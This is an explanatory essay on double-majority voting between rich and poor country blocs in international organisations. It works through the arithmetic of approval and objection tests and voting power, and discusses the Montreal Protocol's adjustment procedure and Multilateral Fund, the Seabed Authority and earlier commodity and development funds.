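# Double Majorities Across Developed and Developing Country Blocs

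## What a double majority between country blocs is

A double majority between country blocs is a voting rule for international organisations. The organisation divides its member states into groups, usually richer and poorer ones, counts each group's votes separately, and adopts a decision only if it has enough support in every group. Governments have included versions of this rule in the treaty that protects the ozone layer and the body that regulates mining on the international seabed, and a similar rule in a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Anyone designing an international agency for AI would face the problem that led to these rules, because a few states do most of the advanced AI development and have most of the computing power it needs.

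States are equal in law but very unequal in population and in what they contribute to international organizations. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations*, counted 50,000 citizens of India for every citizen of Palau, and found that Japan paid 1,600 times as much towards the regular UN budget as Bangladesh, yet each of the four had one vote in the United Nations. Under that rule, the many states that pay little can outvote the few that pay most or hold the technology, but winning the vote does not guarantee that those few will provide the money. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to create a lending body under their control, the UN Capital Development Fund. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, reports that it failed, in part because developed countries objected to the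 voting structure and withheld support.

Votes in proportion to money turn the problem round. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, mostly counts votes by economic size. It also gives every member an equal ration of "basic votes" to soften the effect, but the ration was a fixed number while the other votes grew with the world economy. Basic votes made up 11.15 percent of the total in 1946 and about 2 percent by the time O'Neill and Peleg wrote; they called them "no more than a nod to equality". (A later reform brought the share back to around 5 percent.)

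Both sides can appeal to fairness, since a state that pays for an activity can reasonably expect more say in it. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) attribute the trouble to the difficulty of designing a rule that lets members decide efficiently and still protect their legitimate interests, rather than to selfish great powers.

Zamora's classification includes three broad ways for organisations to recognise inequality: weighting votes, raising the majority that a decision needs, or reserving seats on the executive body for particular states. Zamora's "concurrent majorities", which require a special majority in each of several blocs, are a form of the second. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) sets out this classification, as part of a series on whether governments should develop advanced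 AI together. The overview is a self-described rough note that takes much of its information from conversations with language models, and its entry on one of the bodies most relevant to bloc voting is misleading.

### The basic terms

Suppose an organisation has forty members, thirty poor and ten rich.

- A *bloc* is a group of states whose votes the organisation counts separately from those of other groups. The ten rich states could form one bloc and the thirty poor states another.
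- A *double majority* is a rule under which a decision must pass two separate counts, here usually one in each bloc. A motion with all thirty poor votes and four rich ones has 34 votes out of 40 and still fails, because four out of ten is not a majority of the rich.
- A *supermajority* is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. Two thirds of forty is 27 votes, which the poor states can supply without any help.
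- States *present and voting* are those that cast a yes or no vote; absent and abstaining states drop out of the count. If 24 states vote yes, 8 vote no and 8 abstain, the motion has three quarters of the states present and voting but only 60 percent of the membership. Drafters do use both bases, and in the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948) they used both in one article on amendments.
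- *Consensus* is adoption without a vote when no state present formally objects. The record for the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development* (1964) reads "adopted without vote".
- The *default outcome* is what happens if the members adopt no decision. Usually the old rules stay in force, but at the World Trade Organization a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject it, as Forethought notes, so there inaction favours the winner of the case.

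In the supermajority example, a single count of all forty members would need a threshold of 36 votes to guarantee that no motion passes without a majority of the rich states. Any five states, rich or poor, could then block a motion. Separate counts give the rich bloc the same guarantee without giving every group of five states a veto.

### Vetoes, weighted votes and two-house legislatures

A veto lets a single state block a decision. At the IMF, amendments and changes to members' financial shares need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone with about 17 percent, a figure Forethought takes from Posner and Sykes. In the forty-state organisation, no rich state can block a motion alone. If everyone votes, at least five of the ten rich states must oppose it. A double majority works more like a veto when a bloc is very small or when one large member holds many of the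 bloc's votes.

Weighted voting adds all votes into one total, so a surplus on one side can make up for a shortage on the other. Separate counts prevent this. Once sixteen of the thirty poor states have voted yes, yes votes from the other fourteen can't make up for a shortage in the other bloc. Weighted voting also requires members to accept some measure for setting the weights. Peters (2020), in *Justifying Inequality as Equality*, observes that weighted voting is especially likely where an organisation plainly cannot work without a certain group of states, as with banks and bodies that manage trade in a commodity. Deep-sea mining had no such measure when Zamora wrote. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Zamora pointed out that the activity was new and had no major producers or consumers whose trade could be measured. The two methods can also be combined, with separate counts for each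 bloc and weighted votes within it.

Each bloc represents only its own members, and each state votes once, in one bloc. Some scholars call blocs "chambers", but they differ from the houses of the US Congress, each of which represents the whole country. A senator and a representative from the same state often vote in opposite ways. O'Neill and Peleg argue that a two-house system between governments would make no sense, since one government's delegates would vote identically in both houses.

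Bloc voting is easy to confuse with another kind of double majority, in which the same votes are counted in two ways. In the seventeenth century, a Jewish congregation in the Moravian town of Kremsier asked its new rabbi, Menahem Mendel Krochmal, to settle a disputed election for a synagogue official. Forty of the forty-five members had backed one candidate. The other five were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60 percent of the tithes. By old custom, a candidate needed a majority of both people and money, and the rabbi upheld the custom. O'Neill and Peleg propose the same method for international bodies under the name "voting by count and account". Each member votes once, and the organisation tallies the votes first equally and then by contribution. The EU Council similarly counts both states and population, and Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic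 deficit* (2007) proposed counting both states and weighted votes at the IMF.

Here every member appears in both tallies, so nobody has to decide whether a given state is rich or poor. With blocs somebody does.

O'Neill and Peleg also used theoretical calculations and UN voting records to estimate how much harder it is to pass a proposal under their rule. They concluded that the rule is only slightly more conservative than an ordinary majority. This result assumes that both thresholds are 50 percent, but they knew of no organisation that had set them so low. For instance, the special fund that the oil exporters' organisation OPEC created in 1976 required approval from two thirds of its members, representing at least 70 percent of contributions.

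### Bloc voting before 1987

Separate vote counts for groups of states came into use through trade in raw materials. Under a commodity agreement, countries that sell and buy a product such as wheat or coffee try to steady its supply and price, which neither side can do alone. Coffee exporters, for example, accepted quotas on their shipments, and importers agreed to refuse coffee from member countries that arrived without a certificate of origin. Without the importers' agreement, exporters would have shipped coffee beyond their quotas.

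When governments planned an International Trade Organization after the Second World War, they wrote this mutual dependence into the rules. A 1947 draft, held in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, allowed at most two groups of countries in each commodity agreement, with an "equal voice" between them. The final Havana Charter of 1948 gave importing countries as a group the same number of votes as exporting countries on matters of substance. The charter never took effect. 53 governments signed it, but only Liberia ratified it, according to UNCTAD's own history, *UNCTAD at 50*.

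The voting principle lasted longer than the charter. Under the wheat agreement of 1949, also in Papers Past, the importing side and the exporting side each held 1,000 votes. Each country received votes in proportion to the wheat it had guaranteed to buy or sell, with a minimum of one. Later commodity bodies often divided 100 of each side's 1,000 votes equally among its members, as O'Neill and Peleg describe, and a motion might need a simple or a two-thirds majority on both sides. The cocoa agreement, in the text that UNCTAD publishes, even alternated the chair each year between exporters and importers.

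These blocs were based on trade rather than wealth. Coffee exporters were mostly poor, but wheat exporters included the United States and Canada. The system also did not protect all members of a bloc equally. Zamora judged that the weighting inside each side gave "a few large producers or consumers substantial veto power".

Blocs based on wealth and politics came with the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), a forum on trade and economic development that first met in Geneva in 1964. Developing countries had lost the trade organisation in which they had won some concessions, and they resented the IMF and the World Bank, where votes followed economic weight. As more developing countries joined the UN, its membership rose from 60 to 99 between 1955 and 1960, according to the account of UNCTAD's history, and the United States could no longer count on a majority in the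 General Assembly. Some 2,000 delegates from 119 countries came to Geneva, and the journal article *The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development* describes the conference as the first major one to divide sharply between North and South instead of East and West.

UNCTAD's members worked in three main blocs: the Group of 77 for developing countries, Group B for the developed market economies and Group D for the socialist states. Each bloc normally agreed a common position before any vote, and members seldom broke ranks. UNCTAD counted all its members' votes together, so its rule was not a double majority, although Forethought lists it as a majority "within formalised blocs". Zamora records that a simple majority was enough for procedural questions and for every decision of its executive board. By about 1980 developing countries were 116 of the 154 members, enough to carry even a two-thirds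 vote on their own. The founders provided a formal conciliation procedure for reaching a common position before a vote, but according to Forethought, members never used it and the blocs settled matters informally. UNCTAD therefore gave states practice in bargaining as blocs, but an outvoted bloc could not block a decision.

In the 1970s developing countries extended their campaign against weighted voting to the financial institutions. A UN programme of action in 1974 called for fairer voting in the IMF and the World Bank, and the Group of 77 repeated the demand in its Manila Declaration two years later. In principle, developing countries wanted one vote per state. Zamora reports that in February 1976, after failing to get this in the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a new UN fund for farming in poor countries, they declared that they would "continue to fight" for it everywhere.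 Some, however, still accepted weighted votes in development banks and commodity agreements.

The agricultural fund compromised by giving developed countries, OPEC members and other developing countries about a third of the votes each and letting each group divide its own share. The developed countries distributed most of their votes by contribution, while the other developing countries, the poorest group, divided theirs equally. This group had pledged $9 million of roughly $1 billion, so giving it a third of the votes was a large concession by the states that provided most of the money.

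A similar bargain had produced the African Development Fund in 1973. African governments had kept rich countries out of their regional development bank to escape their influence, but then found it hard to raise private capital. The new fund admitted the rich countries and gave each side 1,000 votes. Zamora suggests that the rich countries accepted this split partly because the sums were small and the fund would hardly affect their economies. They may be less willing to accept it for something they care about more.

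An equal split of votes also protects each bloc less than a double majority does. If a fund divides 2,000 votes equally between two blocs but decides by a simple majority of the total, a united bloc needs only one vote from the other to pass a decision. By 1979, negotiators at the UN conference on the law of the sea were arguing over this kind of protection for a future seabed council. Developed countries wanted a small group of opponents to be able to block a decision, and developing countries wanted to require a larger one.

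### Three institutions that need both groups

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries made and used most of these chemicals at the time, but rising production in countries such as China and India could have undone their cuts. Those countries wanted money and substitute technology before they would join.

The Global Environment Facility was created in 1991 and took its present form in 1994. It funds projects in developing countries that benefit the global environment, such as protecting species or cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Rich countries supplied most of the money, but many of the forests, species and cheaper opportunities to cut emissions were in developing countries, whose governments had to agree to the projects.

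The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, and its 36-member Council decides who may explore or mine there. Industrialised states had capital and machinery, but a mining company also needed a legal title that the rest of the world would recognise, and developing countries were numerous enough to grant or refuse one.

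## How the arithmetic decides who can pass and who can block

Governments can make a decision depend on a bloc's support in two ways. Under an *approval test*, a decision passes only if a majority in each bloc votes for it. Under an *objection test*, a decision passes unless a majority in some bloc votes against it. When every state votes, the two tests can give different results only if a bloc ties. If ten rich states split five to five, neither side has a majority, so the decision fails the approval test but passes the objection test.

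The effect of an abstention depends on whether drafters count only the votes cast or all members. Let *Y* be the yes votes in a bloc, *N* the no votes and *M* the number of members. If they count only the votes cast, a decision passes the approval test if *Y* > *N* and the objection test if *Y* ≥ *N*, and abstentions affect neither. If they count all members, a decision passes the approval test only if *Y* > *M*/2, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The objection test then stops a decision only if *N* > *M*/2, so an abstention has the same effect as a yes vote. The table applies all four versions to a rich bloc of ten members.

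| Votes in the rich bloc | Approval, all members count | Approval, votes cast count | Objection, votes cast count | Objection, all members count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 4 yes, 3 no, 3 abstain | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3 yes, 4 no, 3 abstain | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 10 abstain | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Whether a rule counts votes cast or all members can matter more than the size of the majority it requires. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, imagines an assembly of 100 members in which at least 51 must vote. If only votes cast count, 26 yes votes can make a simple majority and 34 can make two thirds. If all members count, even a simple majority takes 51. The US Senate had 34 members when it approved the Twelfth Amendment by 22 votes to 10. That was more than two thirds of the votes cast, but two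 thirds of the membership would have taken 23.

Counting all members, not just those who vote, also lets members help defeat a measure by staying away. Jeremy Bentham condemned absent legislators for "demi-prevarication", but Vermeule thinks it can be useful for absence to hide a member's position, for instance from a narrow interest group the member would otherwise have to answer to. If an approval test counted all members, a rich state that disliked a popular motion could likewise help block it without starting a quarrel.

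*The London Amendment (1990)*, published by the UN Environment Programme, added an approval test to the Montreal Protocol. The test requires separate majorities of those present and voting among the developing countries with delayed obligations and among the remaining parties.

The seabed agreement that the United Nations adopted in 1994 contains both tests. The Council of the International Seabed Authority cannot adopt an ordinary decision of substance if a majority in one of its *chambers*, the agreement's word for blocs, opposes it. But to reject a *plan of work*, an applicant's proposal to explore or mine, that the Authority's experts have recommended, the Council needs a majority of the votes in every chamber. Wolfrum (1995) showed in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex* that in a chamber of four, it takes three members to stop an ordinary decision but only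 two to stop a rejection. The approval test protects the applicant here because the plan goes ahead by default.

The drafters specified "present and voting" for the rejection vote but left those words out of the objection test. If two members of a four-seat chamber oppose a decision, one supports it and one abstains, the opponents have a majority of the votes cast but only half of the chamber.

### Ten rich states and thirty poor ones

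In the earlier example of an organisation with ten rich and thirty poor members, 27 poor states can supply a two-thirds majority on their own when everyone votes. A *blocking coalition* is a set of states whose opposition is enough to stop a decision. Without bloc tests, the smallest one in this example has fourteen members, so the rich states can block only if at least four poor states join them.

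A motion still needs 27 votes overall. Under the approval test, at least six of those votes must now come from rich states, and five rich states can block a motion on their own. Under the objection test, at least five of the votes must come from rich states, and it takes six rich states to block.

The requirement for a majority within the poor bloc never changes the outcome. Rich states can supply at most ten of the 27 yes votes a motion needs, so at least 17 must come from poor states, which is already a majority of the thirty. Fifteen poor states would have to vote no to fail the bloc's approval test, but fourteen no votes are enough to defeat the motion under the two-thirds rule.

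The overall count can be the redundant part instead. Six votes from rich countries and sixteen from poor ones satisfy both approval tests, and those 22 votes out of 40 are already a simple majority. The two-thirds rule requires five more votes, for a total of 27.

### When a bloc's own test adds nothing

The result for the poor bloc holds more generally. Let the larger bloc have *L* members and the smaller one *S*, and suppose again that everyone votes.

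1. A two-thirds rule requires at least 2(*L* + *S*)/3 yes votes.
2. The smaller bloc can supply at most *S* of them.
3. The larger bloc must therefore supply at least 2(*L* + *S*)/3 − *S*, which simplifies to (2*L* − *S*)/3.
4. This is more than half of *L* whenever *L* > 2*S*.

So once the larger bloc has more than twice as many members as the smaller one, its own test is redundant. At exactly twice the size, a tie is possible. With 10 and 20 members, ten votes from each side make two thirds of thirty, and the larger bloc has split evenly. Its approval test would stop that decision and its objection test would not. (Rounding to whole votes can also make a test redundant a little early, as it does with 10 and 19 members.)

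If a decision needs a share *t* of the votes, the larger bloc's test is redundant once the ratio of the larger bloc's size to the smaller's, *L*/*S*, exceeds (1 − *t*)/(*t* − ½). At a threshold of 60 percent, the larger bloc must be more than four times the size of the smaller. At 75 percent, it only has to be larger. Under a simple majority, the larger bloc's test always matters, because without it the smaller bloc and a minority of the larger one could pass a decision together.

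In a body that decides by a two-thirds majority, poor states that make a concession to get a separate vote may only be getting protection they already have, while the smaller bloc gains new protection.

With two blocs of twenty, both tests matter. A decision still needs 27 votes, but if all twenty states in one bloc support it, only seven more are needed from the other. The approval test raises that seven to eleven. Ten states in either bloc can therefore block a decision under the approval test, while the objection test requires eleven. Any fourteen states across the two blocs can also block it.

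When abstention is uneven, an otherwise redundant test can decide the outcome. In the earlier example of 10 rich and 30 poor states, all the rich states might vote yes, while 5 poor states vote yes, 7 vote no and 18 abstain or are absent. The motion then has 15 of the 22 votes cast, which is more than two thirds, but most of the poor states that voted opposed it. The poor bloc's test therefore stops the motion if that test counts only votes cast. If blocking instead required objections from a majority of all the bloc's members, the motion would pass, because 7 objections are well short of the 16 needed.

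India's constitution has a similar pair of requirements for most amendments, according to Vermeule. Each house must approve them by two thirds of those present and voting and by a majority of its total membership. The second requirement is redundant at full attendance and starts to matter when a quarter of the members do not vote.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Blocking coalitions show what states can do together. To compare individual members, researchers often use a measure that L. S. Penrose proposed in 1946. The measure assumes that every member votes yes or no by tossing a coin. A member's *voting power* is the chance that the others split so that its vote decides the result.

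A member can have votes but no voting power. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) gives the example of Luxembourg in the European Community's Council of Ministers. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed twelve. Any combination of the other five countries' votes was even, so it could never total eleven, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. If every country had voted at random, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time, which is why Penrose's measure excludes that kind of luck.

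A smaller organisation might have a bloc of three states and a bloc of five, and require a majority in each to pass a decision. A state in the bloc of three decides the result if the other two split and the bloc of five is in favour. Each of these has a chance of 1/2, so the state's voting power is 1/4. A state in the bloc of five decides the result if the other four split two to two, which happens in 6 of 16 cases, and the bloc of three is in favour. Its voting power is 3/8 × 1/2, or 3/16. A proposal has a 1/4 chance of passing.

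Under a simple majority of all eight states, a proposal needs five votes and has a 93/256 chance of passing, or about 36 percent. A state casts the deciding vote when the other seven split four to three in favour, which has a probability of 35/128. Under the double majority, that probability is at most 1/4 for any state, so every state has less voting power, including the three that the rule is meant to protect.

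The explanation is that voting power combines two abilities, which the sociologist James Coleman separated in 1971. The power to prevent is the chance that a state could have stopped a proposal that passed. The power to initiate is the chance that it could have rescued one that failed. Felsenthal and Machover give the formulas, which produce these figures for the eight states:

| Rule and state | Voting power | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
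|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, any state | 27.3% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Double majority, state in the bloc of three | 25.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Double majority, state in the bloc of five | 18.8% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The three states gain considerable power to prevent action but lose some power to initiate it. The five states also lose power to initiate action and gain almost nothing in return.

All these figures assume that votes are independent coin tosses, which real votes are not. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this assumption on American and European elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If it were true, the chance that one vote decides an election would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. They found that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters itself, because large elections are close less often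 than coin tosses would make them. They studied mass electorates, but the assumption of independence is at least as doubtful for states that agree on a common position beforehand, as UNCTAD's blocs did. The measure also leaves out how strongly a state cares, what it can offer others for their votes, and who writes the proposal.

Felsenthal and Machover accept that the measure does not describe anyone's actual influence. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which gives people the same formal rights but does not make them equally successful. They think a constitution should be judged without assumptions about who will side with whom, because it may last for decades and nobody knows which issues will come up.

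This is a reasonable way to design a council whose alliances shift from issue to issue, but it leaves out the main danger in bloc voting, that the larger bloc will vote together. Suppose the five states always vote alike and the other three still toss coins. Under a simple majority, the five win every time and the three have no voting power. Under the double majority, each of the three keeps its 1/4. The double majority therefore looks bad for the smaller bloc if votes are independent and very good if the larger bloc is united.

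### Decision costs and exploitation costs

A state that joins an organisation faces *decision costs* and *exploitation costs*. Decision costs are the effort of reaching agreement and the losses when useful decisions come late or never. Exploitation costs are the harm a state suffers when others outvote it. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Posner and Sykes explain that a higher voting threshold raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because fewer states can be outvoted. Unanimity eliminates exploitation costs but raises decision costs to their maximum.

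The right balance depends on the members. Posner and Sykes predict that states with similar interests will choose lower thresholds, which makes sense if those states have less to fear from each other. They predict the same for states that care more about the future, presumably because such states can accept a loss today in return for wins later. They expect these to be mostly rich states, so they predict lower thresholds in organisations of rich states than in poor or mixed organisations.

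Posner and Sykes treat separate approval by groups with similar interests as a feature of a voting system, alongside its threshold. A single count can give a small bloc the same guarantee as separate approval only if the threshold is very high. In the eight-state organisation, it would have to be seven votes out of eight. If states vote at random, a proposal has a 9/256 chance, or 3.5 percent, of reaching that threshold, compared with a 25 percent chance of passing under the double majority.

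Negotiators could not get this result by adjusting the number of votes each state holds, either. *Voting Power* mentions rules with two chambers as an example of rules that no list of weights can express, and a short argument proves it for the eight states. Two coalitions that each have two states from the bloc of three and three from the bloc of five can both pass a decision. If the first coalition trades a state from the bloc of three for one of the second's states from the bloc of five, the first has one state from the bloc of three and four from the bloc of five, while the second has three and two. Neither can then pass anything. But the trade does not change their combined weight, so under any system of weights at least one of them would still have enough votes.

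Each additional bloc makes decisions harder to reach. If every bloc has an odd number of members and votes are random, a quarter of proposals pass when two blocs must approve, an eighth when three must and a sixteenth when four must. The extra protection justifies this difficulty only if the blocs match real disagreements. Bräuninger, who modelled voting in organisations with several chambers, argues that multiple chambers are more likely to work better than a single count when each consists of a key group with distinct interests.

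### States that lose inside their own bloc

A double majority protects a majority of each bloc, or half of it under an approval test, but it does not protect a state that disagrees with its own bloc. In the organisation of forty, six rich and 21 poor states could ban a product that the other four rich and nine poor states export. The thirteen exporters would lose, whereas five rich states with a much weaker objection could block the ban by themselves. Even if one of the four rich exporters made most of the world's supply, it would have only one vote in a bloc that had approved the ban.

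Smaller blocs would help such a state, but they come closer to giving each member a veto. Some states may also belong to no bloc. Wolfrum points out that Seabed Council members outside every chamber can block a substantive decision only by joining the thirteen votes needed to defeat the overall two-thirds majority.

Ordinary bloc tests count opponents without measuring how much they stand to lose. Posner and Sykes favour, in theory, quadratic voting, in which members can buy extra votes on an issue at a price that rises with the square of the number they buy. A state with a great deal at stake could then outvote several that hardly cared. They concede that governments may find the idea too new or unusual to adopt soon.

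A state's remaining protection is to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted voting than where they decide unanimously. They interpret a free right to leave as insurance for weak states against later changes in policy. A state that leaves gives up the benefits of membership along with the obligations.

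## Binding states that voted no: the Montreal Protocol

A treaty and any later changes to it normally bind only the states that accept them. The Montreal Protocol makes an exception for changes to how fast its parties phase out the chemicals it already covers. These changes, called *adjustments* in the treaty, bind every party without ratification, including any that voted against them.

If an adjustment goes to a vote, it must pass the approval test that the London Amendment introduced. The test divides the parties into two blocs, the *Article 5 parties* (developing countries with delayed obligations) and all other parties (mostly developed countries).

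### How an adjustment becomes binding

The procedure in Article 2(9) has six steps in the current text of the treaty, published as *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments, but an assessment does not oblige them to adopt one.
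2. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties "make every effort" to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two thirds of all parties present and voting, a majority of the Article 5 parties present and voting, and a majority of the other parties present and voting.
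5. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision.
6. Six months after the notification goes out, the adjustment takes effect for everyone, unless the decision sets a different date.

A proposal therefore needs at least a year to become binding. The parties adopted the first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

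Article 2(9) has no test for when efforts at consensus "have been exhausted". A party that expected to lose a vote could always argue that the delegates should keep talking.

### What needs an amendment instead

An adjustment can change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the treaty already lists, and it can correct the ratings used to compare the damage different chemicals do. Adding a chemical to the list, creating a fund or changing the voting rule requires an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it.

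The London meeting used an adjustment to tighten the existing schedule for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, and an amendment to bring ten more CFCs and two solvents under control.

Amendments are easier to adopt than adjustments. If consensus fails, an amendment needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, with no separate majority in each bloc. The difference makes sense because a bloc that dislikes an amendment can decline to ratify it, while an adjustment binds the bloc even if it votes no.

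Requiring ratification causes delay. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry had started using these gases to replace chemicals that the treaty was phasing out. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate strongly. The amendment took effect in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had done so, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

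States that stay out of an amendment face some pressure to join. Under the trade rules that UNEP publishes with the London Amendment, a party that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. Once the trade ban on that chemical takes effect, the other parties must stop trading it with that state.

The Kigali Amendment also widened Article 2(9). The parties can now adjust the listed *global warming potentials* used to calculate HFC consumption. These values express how strongly a gas warms the climate compared with carbon dioxide. Because HFCs are now controlled substances, a future meeting could also speed up their phase-down by adjustment. Presumably this would affect only parties that have ratified the amendment, since the others have no HFC schedule to speed up. The amendment did not change the voting rule adopted at the London meeting.

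### From consumption to bloc majorities

The original 1987 treaty already allowed adjustments to bind states that voted against them, but it protected large users of the chemicals rather than blocs. The London Amendment replaced that protection with a required majority in each of the two blocs.

| | 1987 rule | London rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overall count | Two thirds of parties present and voting | The same |
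| Additional test | Those in favour account for at least half of all parties' consumption | A majority of Article 5 parties and a majority of other parties, among those present and voting |
| Who can block | More than a third of the votes cast, or parties with more than half of consumption | More than a third of the votes cast, or half of the votes cast in either bloc |
| A large user stays away | Its consumption counts against the proposal | It drops out of the count |

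The last row of the table follows from the denominator each rule uses. The 1987 test measured consumption against the total for all parties, so large users could defeat a proposal by not attending. The London rule counts only parties present and voting, so large users must attend and vote no to defeat one.

The rule for adjustments is easy to confuse with another clause of the 1987 treaty that also mentioned consumption. The treaty scheduled a cut in CFCs to half of their 1986 level. Under the original text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), the cut would go ahead unless the parties decided otherwise by a two-thirds majority representing at least two thirds of consumption. This high threshold made the cut hard to cancel. The threshold of half of consumption applied to new adjustments, where the default was to leave the schedule unchanged.

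Developing countries gained from the London change, which required a separate majority of their bloc. They used few of the chemicals in 1987, so the consumption test did not help them, and they could block an adjustment only by supplying more than a third of the votes. The change also shifted influence within the developed bloc, where Norway's vote now counts as much as that of the United States.

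The large developed users lost a way to block adjustments, though they would probably have lost it soon anyway. They had to phase out CFCs first, while Article 5 parties could delay for ten years and increase their use in the meantime. A consumption test based on current figures would therefore have gradually shifted the power to block to a few big developing countries, such as China and India once they joined. The new rule gave developed countries more lasting protection, whether or not the negotiators intended it, because it required a majority of them however little they consumed.

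The change was part of a larger bargain that offered developing countries money and technology for joining the treaty. In *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, Gallagher (1992), who attended the London meeting as legal adviser to an Australian youth delegation, says it would set the pattern for later environmental deals between rich and poor countries. The meeting created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the extra costs of developing countries' compliance, and applied the same double majority to the parties' decisions about the fund.

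### The developing-country majority in today's numbers

Of the 198 parties, 147 are Article 5 parties and 51 are not. One of the 51 is the European Union, which votes only in place of its member states, so at most 197 votes are available. If everyone votes, an adjustment needs 132 votes. The developed bloc can cast at most 50, so at least 82 must come from Article 5 parties. A majority of the Article 5 parties is only 74, so their separate majority requirement is redundant. The same is true of the larger bloc's requirement in any two-thirds system where that bloc is more than twice the size of the other.

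The separate test lets 25 of the fifty developed-bloc states block an adjustment. Without it, the Article 5 parties could pass an adjustment alone. Blocking would take 66 votes, so even if all fifty developed-bloc states voted no, they would need sixteen Article 5 parties to join them.

Uneven abstention could still make the Article 5 majority matter, as in the earlier example of ten rich and thirty poor states. If all fifty states in the developed bloc vote yes, the Article 5 majority can matter only when 100 or fewer Article 5 parties vote.

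Recent attendance does not come close to this. About 150 parties attended an extraordinary meeting in July 2026, according to the attendance list in the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026), and Article 5 parties outnumbered the others by about three to one. (Only 90 of the 147 delegations that had registered by that morning had valid credentials, which would matter more if anyone expected to count votes.)

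In 1990 the developing countries had a better reason to want the test. Gallagher counts sixty countries at the London meeting, and more than twenty industrialised countries had already joined the treaty, so developing countries could not have outnumbered the others by two to one. An adjustment could therefore, in principle, have passed even if most developing countries opposed it. The test became redundant as more developing countries joined, which the Multilateral Fund was meant to encourage.

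### Equal seats on the Multilateral Fund

The full meeting of the parties sets the Fund's budget and each donor's share, while an Executive Committee of fourteen oversees its spending. Article 5 parties hold seven seats and the other parties hold seven. The committee decides by consensus where it can. If it votes, a decision needs two thirds of the members and a majority of each group (Jakobeit 2004, *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*).

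When all fourteen members vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each side. The four-vote requirement changes the result only when all seven members on one side and just three on the other vote yes, so the decision fails despite meeting the two-thirds rule. Any four members on the same side can block a decision, as can any five members overall. Because the sides are equal in size, the separate count gives both some protection, which is not true of the two blocs in the full meeting.

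Jakobeit describes this structure as a compromise. Developed countries had wanted votes in proportion to financial contributions, as at the World Bank, and developing countries had wanted one vote per country, as at the United Nations. Once the committee started work, both sides found that the worries they had voiced were largely irrelevant. In 2004 the committee was still deciding by consensus.

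The treaty gives developing countries protection besides votes. The Fund spends money in a country only with that country's agreement. An Article 5 party can also notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do, which requires the same double majority. This protection may be worth more to a developing country than a bloc vote that adds nothing to the two-thirds rule.

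Donors are less secure under the formal rules. If a majority of the developed bloc agreed with enough developing countries, they could vote to raise the contribution of a donor that objected. The United States can block major financial decisions alone at the International Monetary Fund, but here it has only one vote among fifty in the developed bloc. However, a vote to set a contribution doesn't guarantee that the donor will pay it, and the parties have continued to bargain until they agree.

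In November 2026 the parties negotiated into the early hours of a Saturday before agreeing on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Only $360 million of this comes from new contributions, and the rest is carried over. The previous three-year budget was just under $1 billion.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists the seven meetings at which parties have adopted adjustments. The table gives the main change at each.

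| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Full phase-out of the original CFCs by 2000, instead of a 50 percent cut |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC phase-out in developed countries moved forward to 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Lower limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in developed countries |
| Montreal, 1997 | Phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries by 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on what developed countries could still produce for developing countries' needs |
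| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out in developing countries moved forward from 2040 to 2030 |
| Quito, 2018 | Small remaining HCFC allowances extended to uses such as servicing fire-suppression equipment |

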